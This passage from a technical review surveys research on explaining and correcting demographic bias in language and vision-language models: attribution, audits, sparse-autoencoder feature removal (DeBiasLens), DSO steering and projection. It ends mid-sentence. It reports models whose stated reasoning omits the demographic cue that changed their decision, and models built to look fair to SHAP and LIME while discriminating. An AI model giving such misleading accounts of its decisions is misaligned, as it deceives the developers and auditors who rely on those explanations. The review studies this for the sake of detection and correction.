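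Larger experiments on text-only models show the same problem. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) changed one detail at a time in job, loan and university applications. They looked for details that changed a model's decisions but were cited as a factor in its reasoning in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Gender and race met this test in several of the seven models. All of these effects favoured women or minority groups.

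In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from the majority religion. Its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the cases where the decision changed. In one pair of applications that differed only in religion, the reasoning described the same level of debt as a serious problem for one applicant and as outweighed by good credit for the other. A developer who trusted this reasoning would try to correct how the model handles debt, even though religion changed the decision.

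A model can also mention a demographic trait without using it. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics much more often than the other models, sometimes just to say they were irrelevant to the loan. Training a model to reason did not clearly make it more likely to mention its biases. QwQ-32B, which was trained this way, had as many unmentioned biases in the loan task as a non-reasoning model from the same family. This differs from the VLM results on planted cues, perhaps because using a written hint is easier to justify than using an applicant's race.

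*Whose doctor does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured how much different factors influenced language models' choice of doctor. Gender and ethnicity accounted for 3.0% and 3.5% of the total influence, but each appeared in at most 0.03% of the stated reasons.

Removing the openly biased answers is therefore not enough. *Robust or Suggestible?* (2025) tested two language models on drug-safety predictions for patients with different social backgrounds. Excluding predictions that a model justified by the patient's identity raised accuracy, but differences between groups remained.

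### Attribution in hate-speech detection

Attribution does not rely on a model's own explanation of its output. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) tested whether attribution helps with bias in models that detect hate speech. The paper studied only text models and looked at words that name a race, gender or religion.

To measure bias in a single prediction, they replaced the words for group $g$ in a comment $x$ with words for each other group $g'$. *Individual unfairness* is the resulting change in the probability $f_{\hat{y}}$ of the model's original prediction:

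$$\text{IU}(x)=\left|f_{\hat{y}}(x)-\frac{1}{|G|-1}\sum_{g'\neq g} f_{\hat{y}}\left(x^{(g')}\right)\right|$$

Here $G$ is the set of groups and $x^{(g')}$ is the rewritten comment. The researchers then asked whether they could use attribution to detect biased predictions, pick out fairer models and reduce bias during training.

**Detecting biased predictions.** The best attribution methods gave identity words higher scores in comments where the prediction was more unfair. One of these methods, *occlusion*, removes a word and measures how much the output changes. Using another method, the researchers split 4,000 predictions about comments mentioning race into halves with higher and lower scores for identity words. The higher-scoring half had an average unfairness of 5.02 points out of 100, compared with 0.09 for the other half. Asking a language model to flag biased predictions worked less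 well. The 399 predictions that GPT-OSS-120B flagged averaged 4.42 points, but the 3,601 it did not flag averaged 2.35.

Attribution was an unreliable way to choose a fairer model. Measuring unfairness directly on a few hundred comments ranked the models better and usually took less computing. Wang and colleagues suggest that debiasing a model changes how its attributions behave, which makes scores from different models hard to compare. The same problem could affect a developer who compares explanations before and after a correction.

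Penalizing high attribution to identity words during training made the rates of missed hate speech more equal across groups, usually with little loss of accuracy. A similar penalty failed in the depression study, but it was tested at only two strengths, whereas Wang and colleagues usually tried five and chose the one that best balanced accuracy and fairness. This method can't be used on a frozen model because it changes the model's weights.

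After this training, explanations based on attention, which show how strongly the network links one word to another, became much less useful for revealing the bias that remained, especially when the penalty had targeted attention itself. Occlusion still worked. Whether an explanation tracks a cue's influence therefore depends on the method and on whether someone has trained the model to make that explanation look good.

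These results may not carry over to images. Wang and colleagues had a list of identity words, but cues to gender in a photograph are spread across the face, hair and clothing. Occlusion also closely resembles the test it is meant to predict, since both change the identity words and measure the effect. Someone who can edit the input this way can usually measure the bias directly.

Developers can also deliberately make some attribution methods give misleading results. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes models built to discriminate but look fair when explained with SHAP and LIME, two popular attribution methods. It concludes that explanations produced after training cannot certify that a model's decision process is fair.

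### Describing a medical classifier in words

In *Strengths and Limitations of Word-Based Task Explainability in Vision Language Models*, Bertolini, Comte and colleagues (2025) at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested a method that describes in words what an image classifier has learned. They applied it to CLIP and to UniMedCLIP, a medical model of the same type.

The method first trains a simple classifier on the frozen image encoder's output, in this case to recognise an enlarged heart on a chest X-ray. The classifier's learned weights form a list of numbers, $\beta$. The method then approximates $\beta$ by adding up the text encoder's outputs $T(w)$ for a set of words, each with its own coefficient $c_w$:

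$$\beta \approx \sum_{w} c_w\,T(w)$$

A positive coefficient means the word is associated with a prediction of disease. For example, if the classifier treats dark images as healthy, "dark" should get a negative coefficient.

The team first blurred, brightened or darkened the images of only the sick or only the healthy patients. CLIP's coefficient for "blurred" responded to the blur, but UniMedCLIP's barely did. Both models' coefficients responded to changes in brightness.

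The team then made sex a misleading cue by increasing the share of men among the sick patients and reducing it among the healthy ones, in steps up to 25%. The coefficient for "male" should have risen and the one for "female" should have fallen, but neither changed consistently, and "female" generally had the higher coefficient.

Bertolini and colleagues think the word "female" does not match how the image encoder represents female patients. When they used the method to find the most typical male and female X-rays, the results were close to chance. The encoder may still contain information about patients' sex, since Yang and colleagues could read it from a different X-ray model after training a classifier on labelled examples. If so, a correction that used the word "female" to find this information could change the wrong part of the model's activity.

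However, the experiment does not prove that the method missed a bias. The team planted an imbalance in the training data but did not show that the classifiers used it. If the classifiers ignored sex, flat coefficients were the right result. Comparing the classifiers' error rates for men and women on a balanced test set would have helped show whether they ignored it.

### When explanations are worse for some groups

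Explanations can also be less accurate or less useful for one group than for another, and ΔREF is meant to capture this kind of difference. *Gender Bias in Explainability* (2025) points out that attributions may be less faithful, harder to understand or more sensitive to small changes in the input for one gender. A developer who relied on them would find it easier to correct errors for the other gender.

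Veldanda (2026), in *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, tested whether prompts could make written explanations more equal. Five language models justified a fixed decision, such as rejecting a job applicant, in pairs of cases that differed only in the person's demographic details, mainly the name. For the two models with the largest differences, Veldanda then added an instruction either to ignore personal characteristics or to give everyone equally detailed and respectful explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced differences in length, tone, expressions of uncertainty or complexity of language. Qwen3-32B's average difference in length rose from 74 to 101 words with the instruction to ignore personal characteristics, though the increase could be due to chance.

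These differences may have little to do with demographics. Veldanda measured absolute differences, which chance inflates, and did not check how much explanations vary between two names from the same group. Model outputs can vary considerably even when demographic cues stay the same. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), CVs dropped out of GPT-6 Luna's top five 24.5–50.0% of the time when the researchers added demographic cues, and 29.6% of the time when they simply reran the model. If most of the differences between Veldanda's explanations were also ordinary variation, a fairness instruction would probably not remove them.

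Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026), in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, used a more informative design. A simple model made decisions about credit, jobs or education without seeing demographic traits, and SHAP scored how much each feature contributed. Five language models then turned these scores into explanations for the people concerned, which the researchers could check against the scores. They also compared explanations written with the person's demographic traits stated, left out or swapped.

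Some group differences in the accuracy of explanations came from people's circumstances. GPT-4o-mini usually described one to five years of work experience as counting against a promotion, when it had counted in favour. More women than men had experience in this range. As a result, the model correctly described the effect of the most important feature for 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Hiding gender would not fix such an error, but a better model might, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 showed no significant group differences in accuracy.

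Other differences came from telling GPT-4o-mini the students' traits. It mentioned health in 27.9% of its explanations for students in poorer health and 1.8% for the rest. Nearly half of these mentions included a claim that health affected the outcome, although the deciding model had never received health information. A developer who believed these claims would try to correct a bias that did not exist. Leaving the traits out removed most of the differences in content and tone.

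### Using an imperfect signal in an audit

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Claude's remark about demographics, for example, would be a good reason to run a controlled test. Auditors can use explanations to decide what to investigate, then change the input to see whether the suspected cue matters.

Arcuschin and colleagues show how the second step can work with a closed model. They create two versions of each case that differ in one detail, then check whether decisions change more often in one direction than in the other. In a test where they instructed a model to apply known biases without mentioning them, the method detected 85% of them. For a VLM, the paired cases would need edited photographs like those Chen and colleagues made.

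*Position, Not Provenance* (Basu, 2026) proposes a different test for medical VLMs. The test changes a finding in the model's own reasoning, such as the side of the body or the severity of a disease, and checks whether the answer changes to match. This can show whether the reasoning affects the answer, but not whether a demographic cue shaped the reasoning.

An audit won't work if auditors assume a decision is fair because its explanation doesn't mention a group attribute such as gender. Suppose gender changes 400 of 10,000 decisions, and the explanations mention gender for 12% of those 400 and 1% of the rest. An auditor who reads every explanation that mentions gender will find 48 affected decisions and 96 unaffected ones, and miss the other 352 affected decisions. These findings are enough to justify a controlled test of gender's effect, but not to correct the decisions one by one.

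The explanations must also reveal errors about equally well in each group. Suppose a model misses 20 of 100 sick people in each of two groups because of a demographic cue. If the explanations reveal half of these errors in one group and a tenth in the other, and doctors correct every error they find, 10 people will still be missed in the first group and 18 in the second. Both groups benefit, but their miss rates, which were equal, now differ by 8 percentage points.

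Finally, readers have to be able to judge the explanations. In *Believing without Seeing*, He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) asked people to decide whether a VLM's answer was correct without seeing the image. Some participants also saw a score based on whether the details in the explanation were really in the image and whether they ruled out other answers. The score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points and made them less likely to believe wrong answers. The study did not test demographic bias, and checking the details against the image would not be enough to find it, because a model can draw a biased conclusion from a detail that may well be accurate, as when one called a woman a homemaker because she was smiling.

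## Can biased features be found and suppressed inside the model?

A model's written reasoning rarely mentions the demographic cue that changed its answer. Researchers with access to the model's network can instead look for the cue in its internal activity and weaken it there.

DeBiasLens, a method by An and colleagues, finds features that respond to one demographic group and switches them off. Direct Steering Optimization (DSO) searches for changes in activity that make a model's answers more even across groups, regardless of what the changed parts represent. Both methods reduce measured bias. But in CLIP's image encoder, switching off gender features reduced gender skew barely more than switching off random ones. DSO worked better, but it reveals little about where the bias comes from.

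### How DeBiasLens works

An and colleagues presented DeBiasLens at the computer vision conference CVPR in June 2026. It attaches a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of a model's image encoder, text encoder or both.

**Training the autoencoder.** Let $\mathbf{v}$ be the list of numbers that the encoder produces for an image or text. The autoencoder turns it into a longer list of features $\mathbf{z}$, then tries to rebuild the original:

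$$\mathbf{z}=\sigma\left(W_{\text{enc}}^\top(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{b}_1)\right),\qquad \tilde{\mathbf{v}}=W_{\text{dec}}^\top\mathbf{z}+\mathbf{b}_2$$

The function $\sigma$ sets most features to zero. DeBiasLens has eight times as many features as there are numbers in $\mathbf{v}$, but only 20 are active at once. Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $\mathbf{b}$ to make the reconstruction $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{v}$.

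With so few active features, the reconstruction loses information. In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek, 2025), an autoencoder limited to 64 active features failed to reproduce about 17% of the variation in the output of CLIP's image encoder, compared with about 1% for one limited to 256.

Both teams use a *Matryoshka* autoencoder, named after the nested Russian dolls. It learns to rebuild the original at several levels of detail at once, so that a few features capture the broad content and the rest add detail. In DeBiasLens, the main training loss is

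$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}}\left\|\mathbf{v}-\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_m\right\|^2+\lambda\|\mathbf{z}\|_1$$

where $\tilde{\mathbf{v}}_m$ is the reconstruction from the $m$ most active features and $\lambda$ sets the penalty on total feature activity. For image encoders, An and colleagues trained mainly on 86,744 face photographs from the FairFace dataset. For text encoders, they used captions of photographs of men and women.

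**Finding the features.** Only this step needs demographic labels. For each group $g$, the method lists the features that are active in at least 90% of the group's examples. Call this list $\mathcal{E}_g$. It then removes any feature that is also on another group's list:

$$\mathcal{N}_g=\mathcal{E}_g\setminus\bigcup_{h\neq g}\mathcal{E}_h$$

From the remaining features, the method picks the one with the highest average activity in the group. A feature active for 95% of women and 85% of men would count as a "female" feature, because it falls below the 90% cut-off for men. The rule is therefore looser than An and colleagues' description of these features as active for almost everyone in one group but not in any other.

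**Switching them off.** When the model runs, DeBiasLens sets the chosen features to zero and decodes the rest to get $\hat{\mathbf{v}}$. It then mixes the result with the original:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\alpha\hat{\mathbf{v}}+(1-\alpha)\mathbf{v}$$

The weight $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (only the edited reconstruction), and the standard setting is 0.6. If $\mathcal{Z}$ is the set of switched-off features and $\mathbf{d}_j$ is the contribution of one unit of feature $j$ to the reconstruction, the same equation becomes

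$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\alpha(\mathbf{v}-\tilde{\mathbf{v}})-\alpha\sum_{j\in\mathcal{Z}}z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

The last term removes the demographic features. The middle term removes part of everything the autoencoder failed to reproduce, whether or not it relates to demographics. Either term could reduce bias, so a lower bias score does not show that removing the demographic features caused the drop.

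### Bias falls as the model loses information

The table shows how CLIP's results change with $\alpha$ when DeBiasLens corrects either the image encoder or the text encoder. Gender skew is Max Skew times 100 for the 1,000 top-ranked faces. ImageNette is an easy image classification test with ten categories.

| $\alpha$ | Image encoder: gender skew | Image encoder: ImageNette accuracy | Text encoder: gender skew | Text encoder: ImageNette accuracy |
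|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.8 | 99.5% | 16.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.4 | 16.2 | 99.0% | 8.7 | 99.1% |
| 0.6 | 14.2 | 97.5% | 7.1 | 98.5% |
| 0.8 | 11.7 | 88.6% | 9.2 | 96.3% |
| 1 | 10.6 | 59.1% | 13.2 | 87.8% |

The collection has equal numbers of men's and women's faces. If every search were equally skewed, a score of 18.8 would mean that about 60% of the results showed one gender, a score of 14.2 would mean 58%, and a score of 10.6 would mean 56%.

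The image encoder's accuracy falls by 40 percentage points at full strength, probably because its autoencoder learned only from faces and cannot rebuild other images well. An and colleagues caution that the reconstruction may shift towards the autoencoder's training data, so they mix in the original.

Losing information can itself reduce skew. A search engine that returned 1,000 random faces from this collection would score only about 2.4. The test cannot detect this loss, because a query about a personality trait has no correct set of faces. The fall from 14.2 to 10.6 as $\alpha$ rises from 0.6 to 1 is therefore hard to count as a gain in fairness.

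The starting figures are also inconsistent. At $\alpha=0$ no correction is applied, so the image and text columns should match, but they show 18.8 and 16.7. The paper's main comparison reports the same corrected scores for queries about adjectives, 14.2 and 7.1, but a starting score of 21.9. The improvement at the standard setting could therefore be noticeably larger or smaller, depending on which starting figure is right.

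### Random features worked as well as gender features

An and colleagues switched off random features in the image encoder to test whether the choice of feature mattered. These are the results at full strength, where a lower skew is better.

| Skew measured | Random features off | Gender features off | Age features off | Race features off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 10.6 | 10.5 | 9.2 | 11.3 |
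| Age | 90.1 | 89.9 | 72.7 | 87.8 |
| Race | 57.6 | 56.8 | 63.0 | 43.5 |

At full strength, switching off gender features lowered gender skew by about 8 points from the original model, only 0.1 more than switching off random features. At the standard setting of 0.6, the reduction was about 5 points, and the difference was 0.2. Nearly all of the reduction therefore came from something other than the gender features.

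The most likely source is the autoencoder's reconstruction. Only 20 features are active for any image, so a randomly chosen feature is usually already zero, and switching it off changes nothing. The random control is therefore close to running the autoencoder with no edit.

Age and race features did have specific effects. Switching off age features lowered age skew by 17.4 points more than switching off random features, and switching off race features lowered race skew by 14.1 points more. Some of this difference might come from the number of features switched off. The method picks one per group, which gives two for gender but seven for race, and the paper does not report how many random features were switched off.

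Turning off age features also reduced gender skew more than turning off gender features did. An and colleagues explain that age and gender are correlated in the data, and that 10 of the 25 age features they examined respond more to one gender. In a separate test, gender skew fell by similar amounts with gender features off (8.0%), age features off (8.1%) and race features off (7.9%), which again suggests a shared cause.

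The effect also hardly depended on how many features the method switched off. An and colleagues conclude that editing the single strongest feature per group is enough. But if reconstruction causes most of the reduction in gender skew, the number of gender features switched off would make little difference anyway.

Gender information mostly survived the edit. A classifier could identify gender with 95.9% accuracy from CLIP's original image output, 95.2% from the standard mix and 92.7% from the full reconstruction. An and colleagues argue that reconstruction reduces bias because different images activate different features, so no fixed direction in the output separates the groups consistently. But a classifier can still separate the groups easily after full reconstruction, although the method may change how gender affects a search ranking.

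A direct test would compare the edited reconstruction with the same reconstruction before any feature is switched off. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for language models, because comparing with the original activity would mix the feature's effect with reconstruction error. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests an image classifier with two controls, one that suppresses random features and one that runs the autoencoder without suppressing any. DeBiasLens has only the random-feature control.

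### The text encoder gives better evidence

A search query such as "a photo of a CEO" doesn't specify a gender, but CLIP may represent it as closer to images of men. Switching off a "male" feature in the text encoder could correct this. At the standard setting, doing so reduced gender skew from 16.7 to 7.1 and lowered ImageNette accuracy by only 0.6 points.

An and colleagues also found that switching off gender features in the text encoder had almost no effect on age skew. A general loss of information would probably have affected both gender and age skew, so this result is better evidence that the gender features mattered. However, gender skew rose again to 13.2 at full strength, which the paper does not explain.

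Editing the text encoder worked better than editing the image encoder in a smaller version of CLIP, but not in a larger one. For queries about occupations, the text edit reduced the smaller model's skew from 33.5 to 16.2, while the image edit reduced it to 21.5. In the larger model, skew fell from 31.5 to 27.6 with the text edit and to 20.4 with the image edit. For queries about activities, the text edit raised the larger model's skew from 23.2 to 26.9. Developers would need to test each encoder and type of query separately.

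### Results on generative models

An and colleagues edited only the image encoder of LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL2. They asked yes/no questions about whether people in photographs had certain skills, traits or occupations, and measured the share of questions whose answers differed significantly between photographs of men and women. For LLaVA, this share fell from 62% to 50% at the standard setting and 41% at full strength. LLaVA's score on MME, a general test of perception and reasoning, was 1,440 before the edit, 1,454 at the standard setting and 1,152 at full strength.

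For InternVL2, the share of questions with a significant gender difference fell by 40–50% at the standard setting. Its MME perception score fell by only 2%, but its reasoning score fell by 11% at that setting and 25% at full strength. InternVL2's answers also became more similar across questions. An and colleagues present this as a benefit, but it could mean the model had become worse at distinguishing between skills or occupations.

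An and colleagues report the same accuracy on SB-Bench whether the method switched off gender features or age features. SB-Bench is a set of questions about images where the right answer is that the picture doesn't show enough to tell. In both cases, accuracy at full strength rose from 83.83% to 87.87% on gender questions and from 43.11% to 48.51% on age questions. Either the choice of features had no effect or one result appears twice by mistake. They acknowledge that the features are less specific in generative models than in CLIP.

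Pushing the features below zero instead of switching them off broke InternVL2. Even at $\alpha=0.2$, its perception score fell from 1,647 to 524.

### Removing features without reconstruction error

Developers can avoid the reconstruction problem by subtracting only the unwanted features from the original output:

$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\sum_{j\in\mathcal{Z}}z_j\mathbf{d}_j$$

In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) suppressed 16 gender features in CLIP's image encoder. On FairFace, gender skew for searches such as "burglar" fell from 33.4 to 22.5. Suppressing gender features can therefore have a sizeable effect that doesn't come from reconstruction error, though this study did not suppress random features as a control.

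On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, the effect on skew depended on how the researchers chose the features. When they used a classifier trained to recognise gender, skew rose from 29.4 to 57.4. When they chose the features whose values differed most between men and women, skew fell to 26.3. Both methods severely damaged the model's ability to recognise hair colour. In the group where the model did worst, the AUC fell from 0.755 to about 0.52, little better than guessing.

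Bărbălau and colleagues suggest that the features do not represent gender alone. A "female" feature may represent a person, her hair and her gender together, so deleting it removes all three. Their solution is to take a weighted difference between the male and female features, which should cancel what the features have in common. If $E_S$ contains the encoder weights of the chosen features and $\mathbf{w}$ the weights of a gender classifier trained on them, the method removes the direction $\mathbf{u}=E_S\mathbf{w}$:

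$$\mathbf{v}'=\mathbf{v}-\frac{\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{u}}{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{u}}\,\mathbf{u}$$

This lowered skew to 26.1 on CelebA and 20.4 on FairFace, and kept the worst group's AUC on CelebA at 0.752. The combined direction was more useful than the individual features, though the features are easier to describe.

### A readable feature may not be a part the model uses

An and colleagues support their labels by showing the images that activate each feature most, such as a row of older faces for an age feature. Experiments on language models suggest that this is weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary autoencoders with versions in which key parts kept random values or stayed close to them. The restricted versions scored nearly as well for how easily their features could be described (0.87, compared with 0.90)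 and about the same in a test of precise edits (0.73, compared with 0.72).

On artificial data with known features, three of four autoencoder designs, including a Matryoshka design, recovered only 7–9% of those features in the more realistic setting, while still explaining 71% of the variation. An autoencoder can therefore produce features that look meaningful without finding the ones that make up the model's activity.

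Even a feature that affects the output may not control it reliably. Hoang and colleagues removed features from a language model, testing each one in many contexts, and found that few shifted the output in a consistent direction. If the same is true of VLMs, switching off a gender feature could help with a question about doctors and have a different effect on one about nurses.

### Steering with contrasting examples

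Activation steering can work without a sparse autoencoder. A common method collects examples with and without an unwanted behaviour and uses the difference in the model's average activity. *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation* (2025) calculates the direction as

$$\mathbf{s}=\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{neutral}}-\bar{\mathbf{h}}_{\text{biased}}$$

and adds a multiple of it to the activity while the model generates text. *Contrastive activation addition* (CAA) works in the same way. *Inference-time intervention* (ITI) instead changes selected attention heads, the parts of a network that pass information between positions in the input, by a formula whose values researchers estimate beforehand.

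These methods suit behaviours that a developer wants more or less of, such as truthfulness. Occupational bias is harder to correct this way because a model can favour men for some jobs and women for others. Suppose a model follows the stereotype for doctors 30 percentage points more often than it goes against it, but goes against the stereotype for cooks 20 points more often than it follows it. The average size of the gap is 25 points. If steering shifts both by 20 points away from the stereotype, the gaps become 10 and 40 points, so their average size is still 25.

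### How Direct Steering Optimization works

*DSO*, by Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, uses reinforcement learning to search for changes that directly reduce bias, so it doesn't need a direction chosen in advance.

The model sees a man and a woman with the same occupation side by side and must answer a question such as "Who is the doctor?" A fair model should choose each equally often. For occupation $o$, the gap $\Delta(o)$ is the rate of stereotypical choices minus the rate of anti-stereotypical ones. The main measure averages its size over all occupations $\mathcal{O}$:

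$$\text{Bias}=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{O}|}\sum_{o\in\mathcal{O}}|\Delta(o)|$$

This measure does not let opposite biases cancel out, but it assumes the model must choose one person. The most helpful answer to a blind user would be that both are doctors.

DSO changes the activity $\mathbf{h}$ after the normalisation steps in the language-model part of the VLM:

$$\hat{\mathbf{h}}=\mathbf{h}+\lambda(\mathbf{a}\odot\mathbf{h}+\mathbf{b})$$

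The symbol $\odot$ means each neuron's activity is multiplied by its own entry in $\mathbf{a}$. The entries of $\mathbf{b}$ add a fixed amount. The user sets the strength $\lambda$ after training, where 0 means no change and 1 means full strength.

During training, each answer earns a reward $r$ of −1 if it matches the model's more common choice for that occupation, stereotypical or not, and +1 otherwise. If the model makes the stereotypical choice 70% of the time, its average reward is $0.7\times(-1)+0.3\times1=-0.4$, which is minus the size of the gap. The reward is highest, at zero, when the two choices are equally common. The full training problem is

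$$\max_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}}\ \mathbb{E}[r]-\eta\left(\|\mathbf{a}\|_1+\|\mathbf{b}\|_1\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}}\,\|\,\pi)\le\delta$$

The penalty, weighted by $\eta$, encourages changes to fewer neurons. The constraint limits the KL divergence, which measures how much the answer probabilities of the steered model $\pi_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}}$ differ from those of the original model $\pi$. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that a small divergence limits the loss of other abilities. Accuracy, measured on a scale from 0 to 1, can change by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{2D_{\text{KL}}}$.

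In the experiments, however, they did not enforce the limit. Bias kept falling as the divergence grew, up to values around 64, so they controlled the trade-off with $\lambda$ instead. The proof guarantees nothing at such values, because its bound already reaches 1 at a divergence of 2. Whether the model keeps its abilities therefore has to be tested.

Training used only 600 examples, in which both people had the same occupation. It still required labels for occupation and perceived gender, and a list of stereotypically male and female jobs based on US labour data.

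### Results on five vision-language models

The table gives the average gap in percentage points. "Moderate" DSO uses a strength that keeps accuracy on MMMU, a test of university-level questions with images, within about one standard error of the original model's. Monteiro Paes and colleagues chose the strengths for CAA and ITI to minimise bias without breaking the model.

| Model | Original | Fairness prompt | CAA | ITI | DSO, moderate | DSO, full |
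|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 32.7 | 32.8 | 31.1 | 21.8 | 22.9 | 15.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 25.8 | 24.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 15.4 | 8.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.9 | 27.0 | 28.2 | 27.8 | 23.5 | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.5 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 25.1 | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 30.2 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 31.6 | 24.6 | 23.4 |

Full-strength DSO had the lowest bias for all five models, while CAA increased bias in four of them. In Gemma 3 12B, CAA reduced the overall tendency towards stereotypes from 18.3 to 8.2 points but widened the average gap per occupation. This can happen when steering pushes every occupation in the same direction. On a hiring question, the same model's overall tendency was nearly balanced before CAA and 13.2 points against stereotypes after it, and the average gap rose from 36.7 to 65.4.

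At full strength, DSO reduced accuracy for most models. The next table compares accuracy on MMMU and on questions with a clear answer, where the two people have different occupations.

| Model | Clear questions, original | Clear questions, full DSO | MMMU, original | MMMU, full DSO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 95.7% | 94.0% | 41.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 96.5% | 80.0% | 46.0% | 37.7% |
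| Gemma 3 4B | 92.4% | 82.8% | 40.2% | 39.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 95.4% | 95.4% | 46.7% | 47.3% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 94.8% | 88.0% | 37.0% | 36.6% |

A model that chose at random would have no bias but would answer only half of the clear questions correctly. Some of the reduction in bias for Qwen2.5-VL 7B could have come from such guessing. If the model had started to guess on 35% of questions, its accuracy would have fallen to 80% and its bias to about 17 points. Its bias actually fell to 8.7 points, so guessing would not explain the whole reduction.

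At moderate strength, the same model's bias fell from 25.8 to 15.4 points, while its accuracy on clear questions fell by only 0.8 points. Gemma 3 12B lost no accuracy even at full strength. These results are the most convincing because the models chose more evenly between two doctors and could still tell a doctor from someone in another job.

Chance also raises the measure above zero, even for a perfectly fair model, because it averages absolute gaps. The reported standard errors suggest roughly 120 occupations with about 130 answers each, which would give such a model a score of about 7 points. Qwen2.5-VL 7B may therefore have had little measurable bias left at full strength.

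DSO also reduced bias in text-only models, but one of them left many more questions unanswered. On a task that required working out whom a pronoun referred to, bias in Qwen2.5 3B fell from 60.4 to 5.9 points. On questions with a clear answer, however, its share of "don't know" responses rose from 13.6% to 45.6%.

### The effect of the fairness prompt

The prompt in this comparison described the model as an unbiased person who does not discriminate by gender, race, religion or other sensitive attributes. In four of the five models, the prompt changed bias by at most 1.3 points, which is within the margin of error. In Llama, it raised bias from 30.2 to 39.2 points and lowered accuracy on clear questions from 94.8% to 87.2%.

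The prompt's effect on Llama depended on the question. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues asked whom to hire instead of who had the occupation, the same prompt reduced Llama's bias from 19.7 to 11.5 points. On a second set of images, the prompt again raised bias for identifying occupations, from 30.4 to 39.9 points, and lowered it for hiring, from 14.8 to 8.4. Llama's accuracy on clear questions fell in all four comparisons. A developer who tested the prompt only on hiring would have missed the increase in bias when the model identified occupations.

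Fairness rules also had inconsistent effects in depression assessment and emergency triage. Here the models were given images, so the problem is not limited to text descriptions.

### Finding directions from edited photographs

Contrasting examples can work better when they differ only in the attribute of interest. *GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses photographs that Chen and colleagues had edited to change only the face. It compares a model's activity across versions of the same photograph to find the main directions in which that activity varies with race or gender. It then rotates the activity for each part of a new image away from those directions, with larger corrections for parts that carry a strong demographic signal, such as the face.

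Sun and colleagues tested this on four generative VLMs. In one test, they showed the model pictures of male and female nurses and doctors, asked for each person's occupation, and measured how much more often it answered "nurse" for one gender. This gap fell from 0.600 to 0.025 in one version of LLaVA-1.6 and from 0.400 to 0.175 in Qwen3-VL. Accuracy on a general test of image understanding stayed within 0.6 percentage points of the original for all four models.

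The researchers chose the steering strength on the same tests they reported, so the improvements may be smaller on new images. When they chose it on one set of people and tested it on another, bias still fell every time. The gap between groups would also shrink if a model gave everyone the same occupation.

Strong steering also made the models much worse at recognising the targeted attribute in close-up faces, which could be a problem for users who ask for a description of someone's appearance. On Qwen3-VL, steering at half strength kept race recognition within 4 points of the original and achieved 55% of the full-strength reduction in racial differences on questions about salary and education. Adding a fairness instruction to the prompt instead had inconsistent effects, and increased one measure of racial bias in a LLaVA model by 85%.

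### Does a successful correction explain the bias?

Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe DSO as identifying neurons that contribute to biased outputs. This is true in the limited sense that changing those neurons reduces the bias, which is stronger evidence of influence than a correlation between their activity and gender. But a change can reduce bias without acting on its source, just as adjusting a biased hiring manager's final scores could make the choices more even without showing why the original scores differed.

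The trained values of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ also do not describe what any neuron represents. Although the changes affect less than 0.005% of the model's parameters, they do not locate the bias precisely. To reach nearly the full effect, the team had to change about 60% of the neurons in the normalisation steps, far too many for a person to inspect one by one. Changing 40% left bias slightly higher. Different values might work equally well, in which case the location of the changes would be weak evidence of how the bias arises.

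DeBiasLens has the opposite weakness. Its features have descriptions such as "female" or "older", but in CLIP's image encoder the reduction in gender skew did not come from the gender features. Its age and race features come closer to explaining a bias, because they have descriptions and switching them off had a specific effect.

The changes found by DSO would become an explanation if researchers could say what the affected neurons respond to and use that to predict new results. For example, if a group of neurons responded to a man's face in a medical setting, researchers could predict that editing only the face would change both the neurons' activity and the model's choice of doctor, and that blocking the neurons during the edit would keep the choice the same. Until someone runs such a test, DSO is a trained correction, and developers should judge it by its results.

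## Do simpler corrections that use no explanation work as well?

DeBiasLens looks for gender features before editing a model, but a developer can also remove gender information without knowing how the model uses it. In the most direct comparison, on image search with CLIP, DeBiasLens left the least gender skew for two of four query types, and methods that use no explanation left the least for the other two. For generative models, developers can put worked examples in the prompt, but even balanced examples can widen the differences between groups.

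### Removing a gender direction

*Projection* removes the part of an *embedding* (CLIP's list of numbers for an image or text) that lies along a demographic direction. To find a gender direction, a developer can subtract the embedding of "a photo of a man" from that of "a photo of a woman", then scale the result to length 1. With this direction as $\mathbf{v}$ and the identity matrix as $I$, a query $\mathbf{q}$ becomes

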